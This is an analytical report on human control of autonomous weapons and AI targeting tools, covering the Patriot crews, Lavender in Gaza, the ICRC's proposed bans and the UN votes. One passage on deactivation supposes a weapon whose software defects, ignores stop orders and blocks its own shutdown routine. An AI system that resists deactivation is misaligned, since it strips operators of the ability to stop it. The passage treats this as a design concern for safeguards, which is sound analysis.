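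Hawley doubts that more control would be enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. They lose practice, stop checking and are slow to notice when something changes. He had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, but the Army took the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War as a reason to trust the automatic mode, and afterwards cut the crews' training and experience. A general later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

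Other air-defence systems have the same problem. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued automated features in 28 of them and examined failures involving four, including the Patriot and the Tor-M1. An Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran was expecting American retaliation, and its air defences were on the highest alert. According to Iranian officials, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get authorisation, but the message did not get through. He had about ten seconds to decide. Iran blamed human error, but Bode and Watts think such explanations miss how much the system had shaped the decision by the time it reached him.

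Bode and Watts concluded that decades of upgrades had left operators with a role that was minimal but "impossibly complex". The operators had little to do for most of the time, then had to judge within seconds whether the software was wrong, often without knowing how it had produced its output. Bode and Watts argue that armies have come to accept this as normal, although no government explicitly agreed to it. Their evidence about the operators' role is strong in the cases they studied. But they chose those cases because something had gone wrong, so the study cannot show how often operators catch mistakes.

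### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Decision-support systems propose targets or plans, but a human formally decides whether to attack, so the systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Israel's armed forces have used several in Gaza since October 2023, including the Gospel, which lists buildings to attack, and Lavender, which scores residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly decide how high a score makes someone a target.

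The best-known claims about Lavender come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war, when Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers did not have to examine why it had marked someone, even though the army knew that about 10 per cent of its markings were errors. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. An officer identified as B., quoted from the same investigation by the American news site Common Dreams, said he handled dozens of targets a day and felt that he added nothing as a human.

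If the 10 per cent figure is right and applies to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male could not reveal the error for any of the men among them. The number of targets alone also makes a poor explanation for the short review time. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take about 6,200 hours, roughly what 40 analysts could do in 20 eight-hour days. Qualified analysts are scarce in wartime, but the time given to each review still depends on staffing and priorities. An army can usually postpone an attack on a man in his house, an option a Patriot crew does not have when a missile is incoming.

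The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it was allowed to attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm.

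Some of the dispute can be settled without relying on the anonymous officers' accounts. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) draws on a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. It learned the characteristics of people the military already suspected and searched for others who shared them. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military had a tool like "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the military used these tools, or what other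 intelligence was combined with them.

There is therefore good evidence that the tools exist, but the 20 seconds, the 37,000 names and the error rate rest on the officers' word. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody can fully verify such claims without access to the systems, though it judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, found the two sides' accounts at least partly compatible. Israeli academics say that further vetting happens in a "target room". If so, the 20 seconds were only one stage of the review. The IDF's reply also describes what its directives require, and officers may have done less. In 2023, an Israeli intelligence source had already called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all",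 according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

### Almost a thousand targets in a day

Less is known about what human operators could stop in the 2026 war with Iran. US forces used a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post article. The same article reported that negotiators in Geneva had deleted a clause requiring humans to check targets identified by AI. The summary includes no Pentagon response to the figure and no information on how long people spent reviewing each target.

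At a thousand targets a day, one officer working around the clock would have had an average of 86 seconds to review each target, while fifty officers would have had 72 minutes. An outsider could not conclude from the pace alone that the review was superficial. They would also need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what information they had besides the chatbot's output and how many proposals they rejected.

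### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Psychologists call excessive trust in a computer's output automation bias. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

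This suggests that a short introduction to an AI system may make operators trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors, which fits Hawley's complaint about the brief training of Patriot crews. But the participants were members of the public who were not under fire, so a commander cannot use the experiment to estimate how many bad targets a trained officer would approve at the end of a night shift.

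Operators can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. Bode and Watts note that the ship's instruments correctly showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, but the crew disregarded them. Better use of the automation might have saved the passengers. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports highly automated defences against large numbers of incoming missiles, because people who had to approve each shot would be overwhelmed.

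The evidence that automation reduces error is weaker for target selection. Israel's military claimed that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Critics called the system unproven at best. Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. Even if software lowers the error rate, the total number of errors can rise when it lets an army attack many more targets.

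CNA, an American military research organisation, judged in *AI and Autonomy in War* that the real risk from the most common fears about military AI was low, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that has other safeguards. This is a reasonable reply to people who picture a machine acting alone, but in the Tornado case the larger process also failed. The IFF, the link to headquarters and the planning of flight routes all contributed to the shootdown. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the 2003 shootdowns as evidence that automation can remove some human errors while introducing new kinds. A human reviewer is most useful against these new errors when she can detect them without relying on the same software.

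### What a legal text could require

Since 1987, according to Bode and Watts, US law has allowed missile-defence systems such as the Patriot to use lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody defined what counted as such a decision. In Hawley's experience, the rule had little effect, and officials considered it met even if it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". The order to bring the launchers to ready might have satisfied the rule, although by Hawley's account the director did not know that he was deciding to fire.

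Bode and Watts would write three more specific conditions into international law: operators should understand how the system selects targets and where it is known to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. They add that operators should of course be able to abort an attack. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the US Congress for a statutory minimum of human involvement in lethal force. How well such rules would work depends on whether negotiators can make them specific enough for an inspector or a commander to check.

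Time is the easiest part of human control to put into numbers, but no single minimum would suit every weapon. Requiring operators to consider each target for five minutes would make missile defence impossible. A minimum review time would be practical for planned attacks on people or buildings, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. It would have prevented a 20-second review in Gaza, if the target received no other review. It would not have guaranteed a careful review, since an officer could wait five minutes and then approve the target anyway.

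Independent information probably mattered more than time in the Tornado case. With another minute and the same display, the crew might have seen the computer correct its error, but with a working link to headquarters they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft immediately. A treaty could require at least one source of information other than the targeting software, and it could forbid a battery from firing without a working link except in defined emergencies. Armies can check equipment and codes before a deployment. The drafters would have to define "independent", because otherwise two batteries with the same software would count as two sources.

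Workload can also be measured, so a text could limit how many proposed targets one person reviews in an hour and require records of each review. Governments would resist showing those records to other countries, but their own investigators could use them. Under such a limit, an army that wanted to attack more targets would have to assign more reviewers, which it can otherwise avoid by using software.

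Understanding and vigilance are harder to legislate because they are states of mind. A treaty can require a training course, but soldiers can pass one by learning a drill, as Patriot crews did. A better requirement would be to test reviewers in exercises that mix false targets with real ones, and to suspend a system if its reviewers approve too many false targets. The British inquiry's finding that the Patriot crew had little training in identifying false alarms supports such a test, though an exercise cannot reproduce the fear of an incoming missile.

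The remaining condition is authority to refuse. A rule could make "no attack" the default whenever a reviewer is unsure, and protect reviewers from punishment for refusing in good faith. That would suit deliberate strikes better than missile defence, where hesitation can also kill people. CNAS recounts that in September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer report of five American nuclear missiles. His orders were to report an attack, but he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and correctly reported a malfunction. His grounds for doubt did not come from the computer, but he had to disobey orders to act on them. A rule that protected such refusals would also have to protect officers whose doubts turned out to be mistaken, because officers cannot know at the time whether their doubts are correct.

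## The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons themselves as well as the way people supervise them. The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation whose work led to the Geneva Conventions. In *Autonomous weapons*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General, it called its approach to weapons "effects-based". It assesses a weapon's actual and foreseeable effects on people, then raises its concerns with governments. This approach contributed to the rules on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

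The ICRC first voiced concern about autonomous weapons in 2011. From 2015 it urged states to agree on limits, but did not specify whether a treaty, policy standards or shared military practice should set them. On 12 May 2021, in *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), it called for new legally binding rules. It said states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people. It said they should restrict all others by type of target, by the duration, area and scale of the operation, and by whether civilians are present, and should require effective human supervision that allows "timely intervention and deactivation".

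The position refers to "human control and judgement" and does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The ICRC has since adopted that phrase, which appears in the full title of its statement of 18 November 2026, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

### A target that nobody has chosen

An autonomous weapon strikes whatever fits its target profile, so the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The ICRC's argument starts from this feature, which it says makes a weapon autonomous, however crude or advanced it is. By this definition, a landmine is autonomous because it explodes under whoever steps on it, while a missile that steers itself to a ship an officer has picked out is not.

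A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge whether an attack is lawful before the weapon has found its target, whereas a pilot about to bomb a bridge can first find out who is crossing it. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, revised December 2025), the ICRC states that the commander must make sure before activation that every strike the weapon could carry out would be lawful, "whoever or whatever may trigger" it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The commander must also allow for any reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances.

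This duty depends on the meaning of "attack", the word that Article 36 feared armies would define too broadly. The ICRC counts each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack. It considers each attack to begin when the weapon is activated, because that is the last point at which a human can make the legal assessment. A week of strikes across a province would then be many attacks, and the commander would have to justify each one. She could weigh the military advantage of several strikes together only if they formed part of one larger attack, for example on an enemy's air-defence system. The ICRC acknowledges that others define "attack" differently.

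No commander could assess every strike that a weapon might make over a city in a month. The limits proposed by the Red Cross would reduce the possible strikes to a number that a commander can assess. For example, a drone with a single missile might search a valley for armoured vehicles for half an hour. Because the time is short and the area small, less can change after take-off. The single missile limits the damage, and an armoured vehicle remains a lawful target throughout. But if the road through the valley is open and an ambulance could drive up during the search, the plan fails the condition that no civilians be present. The commander would have to close the road, pick another place or use a weapon that a person aims.

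### The reasons for the two bans

IHL already prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. The ICRC includes unpredictable autonomous weapons in this category and compares their use to "blind firing". If the software is opaque, neither the lawyer reviewing the weapon nor the commander can tell what will trigger a strike. Investigators cannot explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account. The ICRC is most worried about machine learning that keeps changing how a weapon selects targets after activation, and about swarms whose joint behaviour a commander can only estimate as a probability.

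The ICRC has been less clear about how much AI the ban would exclude. In the *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* of October 2023, António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, described machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description fits a system that keeps learning in the field, but not an image recogniser that engineers train, test and freeze before delivery. A frozen recogniser can still surprise its users, like the one that relied on snow to identify wolves. The 2025 paper, which is more carefully worded, calls for users to be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and names weapons with machine learning as likely to fail this test. In a June advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) singled out "non-deterministic AI". Negotiators would still have to decide what tests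 a frozen system must pass.

The ban on targeting people has a legal and an ethical basis. Legally, a person's protection depends on what she is doing and why, and can change within seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base for her own gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target while she does so. A soldier bending to lay down his rifle moves much like one about to shoulder it. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as a surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC doubts that any target profile could cover all such signals. It adds that a swarm that kept striking soldiers already wounded or surrendering might violate the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

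The ethical objection would remain even if the software made few mistakes. In the ICRC's view, a decision to kill requires deliberation by a person who is morally responsible for it, and without that deliberation nobody has recognised the victim's dignity. A person may also decide not to kill when killing would be lawful, which is impossible when a sensor reading triggers the strike. Article 36 had proposed the same ban, but stressed in *Targeting people* (2019) that the ban would not be enough by itself.

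### Tanks, buses and current practice

Among the limits on other autonomous weapons, the ICRC gives most weight to the type of target. A tank, a military radar or a warship is a military objective "by nature" and remains one after the weapon is activated. Other objects become military objectives only through their location or the enemy's use of them or plans for them. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it returns to its normal route. If a commander activates a weapon against buses of that model at noon, the one it finds at two o'clock may be full of schoolchildren.

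In 2021 the ICRC pointed out that armed forces already observed most of these limits. They used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars, ships and vehicles, for short periods, away from civilians and under supervision. The ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines. A treaty would therefore have required armed forces to give up little that they already had.

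That argument may be losing force. UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls*, a UN video report from August 2026, mentioned unconfirmed reports of fully autonomous drones on the battlefield. If armies come to rely on such drones, a ban will be harder to get. The ICRC observes that the most successful bans, like those on blinding lasers and, in 1868, on certain exploding bullets, came before anyone had used the weapons in war. Anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do.

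### From the 2023 appeal to the proposals of 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric asked states in 2023 to conclude negotiations on a treaty by 2026. They called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". By August 2026 the negotiations had not begun. In a renewed appeal on 25 August, published by the ICRC, the two warned that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing that line. They asked states to start negotiating at once but set no new deadline. The Associated Press noted in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) that they did not ask for a blanket ban on autonomous weapons.

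The ICRC's own demands had changed in the meantime. In 2021 it gave limiting targets to those that are military by nature as one example of a possible restriction. The 2025 paper made this a requirement and added a cap on the number of engagements. It also relaxed the demand for supervision, requiring only that a human be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible".

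On 28 August 2026 the ICRC published its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC judged the draft text negotiated in Geneva a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but proposed two insertions. One would prohibit weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restore a restriction from earlier drafts, limiting the use of autonomous weapons "to military objectives by nature".

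The working paper also covers risks outside the battlefield. If armies develop weapons that select people, police forces, armed groups and criminals may acquire them too. Human rights law allows police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has also called for bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). On 3 December 2026 the ICRC's law blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, an article on the "urgent need to revisit" a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

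### Does existing law suffice?

The ICRC accepts much of the case made by governments that think existing law and national measures are enough. It derives most of its proposals from IHL and believes that a rigorous national review of a new weapon should already impose many of the same limits. But it argues that states disagree about what the general rules require of autonomous weapons, and that a treaty would give developers and commanders a common answer. States dispute the meaning of "attack", for example, so two governments could each send out the same drone for a week and claim to respect IHL, one counting a single attack and the other forty. A treaty would settle the matter only among the states that joined it.

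The ICRC also holds that existing law does not answer every ethical question, which matters for its position on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using them would not carry a significant risk of violations, but this wording leaves room for exceptions. An automatic gun covering a fenced strip that no civilian can enter might comply with IHL, at least until a soldier there tried to surrender. To justify banning the whole category, the ICRC therefore needs the ethical argument or the lesson of landmines, which states first tried to control with fences and monitoring before most chose a complete ban. This counts in favour of a new treaty, because existing law alone would leave each government to judge whether such a gun was lawful.

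### Would a ban on targeting people work in mixed combat?

The proposed insertion distinguishes attacks on objects from attacks on people by what triggers the weapon. A drone that recognises tanks would be legal even though it kills the crew, while one that recognises infantry would not. This avoids part of the problem that the two kinds of attack may be hard to separate, since soldiers fight in, on and beside vehicles. The ICRC points to the mine ban, which covers mines that a person sets off but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, and observes that such rules have not stopped armies from developing weapons against equipment.

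Some cases remain borderline, such as a profile for a motorcycle with a rider, which arguably represents a person as well as a machine. The second insertion would exclude most such cases, because an ordinary motorcycle or pickup truck is not military by nature, so the two proposals work better together than separately. Militaries would also face a disadvantage. A unit under attack from infantry could still use remote-controlled weapons, but it would need a working link and a human decision for each target.

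Compliance would be hard to check because autonomous weapons are much harder to identify than landmines. The ICRC notes that a remote-controlled weapon may need only a software upgrade, or even a change of doctrine, to begin applying force by itself. Sentry guns at some borders already select people automatically and wait for a human to authorise fire. An inspector who examined such a gun after a shooting might not be able to tell whether anybody had authorised the shooting.

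The distinction between tanks and people also reveals a weakness in the ethical argument. If it is wrong for a sensor to trigger a person's death, it is also wrong when that person is inside a tank. The ICRC replies that its ethical concerns extend to every autonomous weapon that endangers people but are most acute when the weapon targets them directly. The legal argument explains the distinction better, since a tank's status as a lawful target is far more stable than a soldier's.

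### Could precise autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The ICRC concludes that autonomy weakens precision. It compares people attacking targets they have chosen with people using weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen, who know less about what they will hit. Supporters of autonomous weapons instead compare the weapons with soldiers, and expect the weapons to be more accurate and to comply better with IHL. The ICRC considers its own comparison the proper one because humans use the weapon in either case. It adds that armies can use new technology to aim more accurately without giving up the choice of target.

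The comparison is the right one, but the ICRC offers no casualty figures to settle it, and the result must depend on which weapon would be used instead. A pilot who drops unguided bombs chooses her target but may still kill more bystanders than Work's dispenser of self-guided munitions would. The proposed rules would allow the dispenser against tanks in an empty desert, so they would preserve much of the benefit he describes. They would prohibit it in a town, where better accuracy could save the most civilians but where the munitions are also most likely to mistake something else for a target.

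The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions under international humanitarian law may require a commander to prefer a weapon that lets a human intervene before the strike, if using it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. By the same logic, the duty could favour an autonomous weapon where it would clearly harm fewer civilians than anything else available. The proposed bans would prohibit autonomous weapons in some of those cases, but would give commanders a rule they can apply without estimating error rates in the middle of a battle.

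### What the deactivation requirement assumes

In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2019) said that to stop a weapon, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical controls. According to Hawley, the Patriot operators who failed to abort the missile that killed the Navy pilot had the controls but lacked awareness of the situation.

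All of these conditions concern the operator and her connection to the weapon. The ICRC assumes that a weapon that receives an order to stop will carry it out. This is reasonable for a ship's gun whose operator can cut the power, but a defecting system could receive the order over a perfect link and continue its attack.

The 2025 paper adds a safeguard for weapons that a human cannot feasibly supervise and deactivate. Such a weapon would need an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that ends its operation as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the purpose for which the user launched it. In IHL, "feasible" means practically possible given all the circumstances, including military ones, so a government could argue that jamming or the speed of combat rules out human intervention. The ICRC warns commanders that such features do not by themselves fulfil their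 duty to take precautions.

These mechanisms would stop a weapon that had lost contact with its operator. They would stop a weapon whose software was acting against its operator's commands only if that software could not block them. A separate timer that cut the power might work, but a shutdown routine inside the same software might never run. The ICRC asks for an "effective" mechanism but does not require it to be independent of the software that selects targets. The safeguard also applies only where human deactivation is not feasible, so a supervised weapon with a good link could be built without one. If that weapon stopped responding to commands, its operator might have no other way to stop it.

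The ban on unpredictable weapons would help more before a weapon is used in combat. The ICRC expects users to understand the risks of malfunction, hacking and unforeseen interactions with other systems before they activate a weapon. If tests showed that a weapon sometimes failed to stop when ordered, its commanders could not reliably limit its effects, and the ban should keep it out of service. If the failure first appeared in combat, commanders would have to rely on whatever means of stopping the weapon its designers had built in.

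## The General Assembly resolutions since 2023

Governments first voted on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly less than four weeks after António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric called for a treaty in October 2023. They have taken up a new resolution every autumn since. All 193 UN members can vote there, including the roughly one third that have not joined the CCW. A resolution needs only a majority, so Russia or the United States cannot block one by voting against it.

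No government has to do what an Assembly resolution recommends. As the trade magazine Computer Weekly pointed out, only the Security Council can pass binding resolutions. The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report, convene meetings or open a conference to negotiate a treaty, but such a treaty binds only the states that join it.

Governments vote on each draft twice, first in the First Committee in early November and then in the full Assembly (the plenary) in December. The table gives the votes for and against, and the abstentions.

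| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | Against in the plenary | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Consultations in New York |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | A call to finish the Geneva text |

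Small changes in the totals mean little, because they depend partly on which delegations were present. The rise from 161 to 166 in 2024 came from five states, including Botswana and Grenada, that recorded a yes vote only in the plenary, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Changes in which states voted no are more informative. India voted no in 2023 but neither opposed nor abstained in 2025, while the United States voted yes in 2023 and no in 2025.

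### 2023: a request for opinions

Austria submitted the first draft. In resolution 78/241, the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise. It asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views on these weapons, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", to invite comments from the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry, and to report within a year. The resolution did not specify what the role of humans should be.

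Russia objected even to this modest request, mainly because of the forum. The verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), shows that its delegate accused the sponsors of wanting to move the subject to the UN and so undermine the expert group in Geneva, where he said all the key states doing research on these weapons already took part. He also rejected any treaty or moratorium, arguing that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators.

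Iran abstained. It objected that the draft did not define "lethal autonomous weapons", brought in human rights and cited an event from which some states had been excluded. The United States voted yes, but with conditions similar to Russia's. It called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum", opposed any parallel process and thought it too early to negotiate a binding instrument. It said states first had to clarify how IHL applied to these weapons, and it considered the draft articles it had submitted with six allies the best way to do that.

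The committee also voted on individual paragraphs and kept the one that mentioned human rights by 148 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Four of the five opponents (Belarus, India, Mali and Russia) are parties to the CCW, which decides by consensus, so any one of them could have had the paragraph removed there. The fifth, North Korea, is not a party.

### The Secretary-General's report and the 2026 target

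Guterres published his report in mid-2024. Many governments and organisations had complained in their submissions that the expert group had made no notable progress after years of talks, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

In the report, Guterres repeated his July 2023 proposal that states conclude a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and to regulate all others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. "Human control or oversight" is more demanding than "the role of humans", though Guterres did not define it either. Because it joins the two conditions with "and", the proposal, read literally, would not ban a weapon that ran without any human control if its users could still comply with IHL, for instance by sending it into an empty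 desert. Such a weapon would fall into the second tier, and the regulations states agreed would determine how strictly they had to control it.

The target had no legal force, but it gave campaigners and sympathetic governments a date to hold others to. Russia objected for that reason, complaining in 2024 of "artificial deadlines". States will miss the target, because at the Review Conference in November 2026 they agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the following two years, as Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

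### 2024: two days in New York

In resolution 79/62, the Assembly convened its own talks. Human Rights Watch welcomed the record number of votes in favour and the creation of a new forum in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). All UN members could now discuss these weapons as full participants for the first time, because earlier talks had been held under a convention that many had never joined.

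Russia explained its opposition in the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). It argued that the sponsors were using inclusiveness as a pretext to open a parallel track. It said that consultations in New York would add nothing, because states outside the CCW could already attend the expert group, and that they might make compromise in Geneva harder. Russia also objected that the draft switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems".

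That last objection has some merit. Without the word "lethal", the term arguably covers a machine that destroys only radars or other drones, and a treaty would have to settle whether it does. But governments can hold informal talks without settling that question, and the expert group had met for years without an agreed definition. The argument about inclusiveness is weaker. A small state can attend the expert group as an observer, but it has no say in whether the group adopts a text, and it may not have diplomats in Geneva who follow the subject.

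The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. The Assembly had not authorised them to negotiate or adopt anything, so their value lay in who attended and what governments put on record. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations, then urged states to meet again in New York and pass a more ambitious resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

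### 2025: back to Geneva

In resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly thanked the participants in the consultations but did not schedule any more consultations. It encouraged "further exchanges" without giving a date or place. Its main request was for the members of the CCW to work towards completing the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations".

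Those last words were new and mattered to the states that want a treaty. But the resolution left the next step to a body in which any CCW party that had voted against it could still block a decision. The preamble also made a concession to the sceptics by recognising that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances".

The United States nevertheless voted against it, as did Israel. China abstained, along with Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States' 2023 objection to a parallel process cannot easily explain the change, since this resolution kept the work in Geneva. The mention of future negotiations may have contributed. But the United States also voted against two other resolutions on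 military AI the same day, which suggests a broader shift in policy under the new administration.

Resolution 80/57 contains one line about human control, in which the Assembly stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" for ensuring responsibility, accountability and compliance with international law. The line is in the preamble, where the Assembly gives its reasons, and none of the four operative paragraphs addresses it. The wording does not specify how much control humans should have. It covers both a commander who activates a drone and cannot recall it and an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds.

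The resolution does not mention intervention, deactivation or loss of control over a weapon. It lists dangers such as an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons to armed groups, which all arise from what people do with the weapons. The resolutions of 2023 and 2024 were meant to gather opinions and arrange talks, and they did not require governments to keep a means of stopping their weapons.

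The Assembly used stronger language the same day in a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. In that text, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), it demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, while the resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes in favour.

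Anything to do with nuclear weapons divides the Assembly, so the 46-vote difference may not be due to the words "human control". Britain, France, Russia and the United States all voted no, even though the US government had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. A government can adopt a principle as its own policy and still oppose an Assembly resolution that demands it.

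In autumn 2026 the First Committee backed a fourth resolution on autonomous weapons. The campaign reported the vote under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more states than had voted in favour in the committee a year earlier. Support in New York has therefore held up since the United States changed its position, but the obstacle in Geneva remains.

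### Should the Assembly take over?

Supporters of a treaty want to avoid the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) accused a handful of major military powers of repeatedly exploiting the rule to block treaty negotiations. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. It argued that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum, that one year would be enough for them, and that willing states should go ahead without any that refused to take part.

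The campaign also pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and by the campaign's count, 66 had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text.

On paper, there are enough votes to begin negotiations, but a government that calls a text a good basis for negotiation has not necessarily agreed to override Russia and the United States. Article 8 would also remove the veto only over starting negotiations, because the conference would still need consensus to adopt a protocol. A conference convened by the Assembly could write its own rules and adopt a treaty by vote, which is the main practical reason to move the talks there.

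The opponents' best argument is that the expert group includes the states that build the most advanced autonomous weapons, and a treaty negotiated without them would bind mainly governments that have none. Small delegations would also have to follow two sets of talks, and governments that dislike a strict treaty could use the milder one as an excuse for not joining it.

### What happened to mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

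Governments have negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW before. In 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban of their own. They opened the Mine Ban Treaty for signature in December 1997, little more than a year later. Norway did the same after CCW members could not agree in 2006 to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. States signed the resulting treaty in Oslo in 2008, and diplomats now call leaving a blocked forum an "Oslo process". Both groups of governments worked outside the UN, but the General Assembly convened the conference that negotiated the nuclear ban treaty of 2017.

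More than 160 states joined the mine ban treaty, but China, India, Russia and the United States did not. Most of the largest military powers have also not joined the cluster munitions treaty. By October 2025 the nuclear ban treaty had 74 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. In 2023 Egypt still called the mine and cluster munitions treaties unbalanced and complained that they had been negotiated outside the UN. India prefers the CCW's protocol on mines because it takes account of the defence needs of countries with long borders.

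The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is a less familiar but in some ways closer precedent. Governments negotiated it under a consensus rule until Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Its supporters then took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. Ten years later Cuba still objected to what it called a "premature vote". But China, which had abstained in 2013, joined in 2020. A government that would not vote for a treaty may therefore accept it later, although a treaty on arms sales restricts armies much less than one on how their weapons select targets would.

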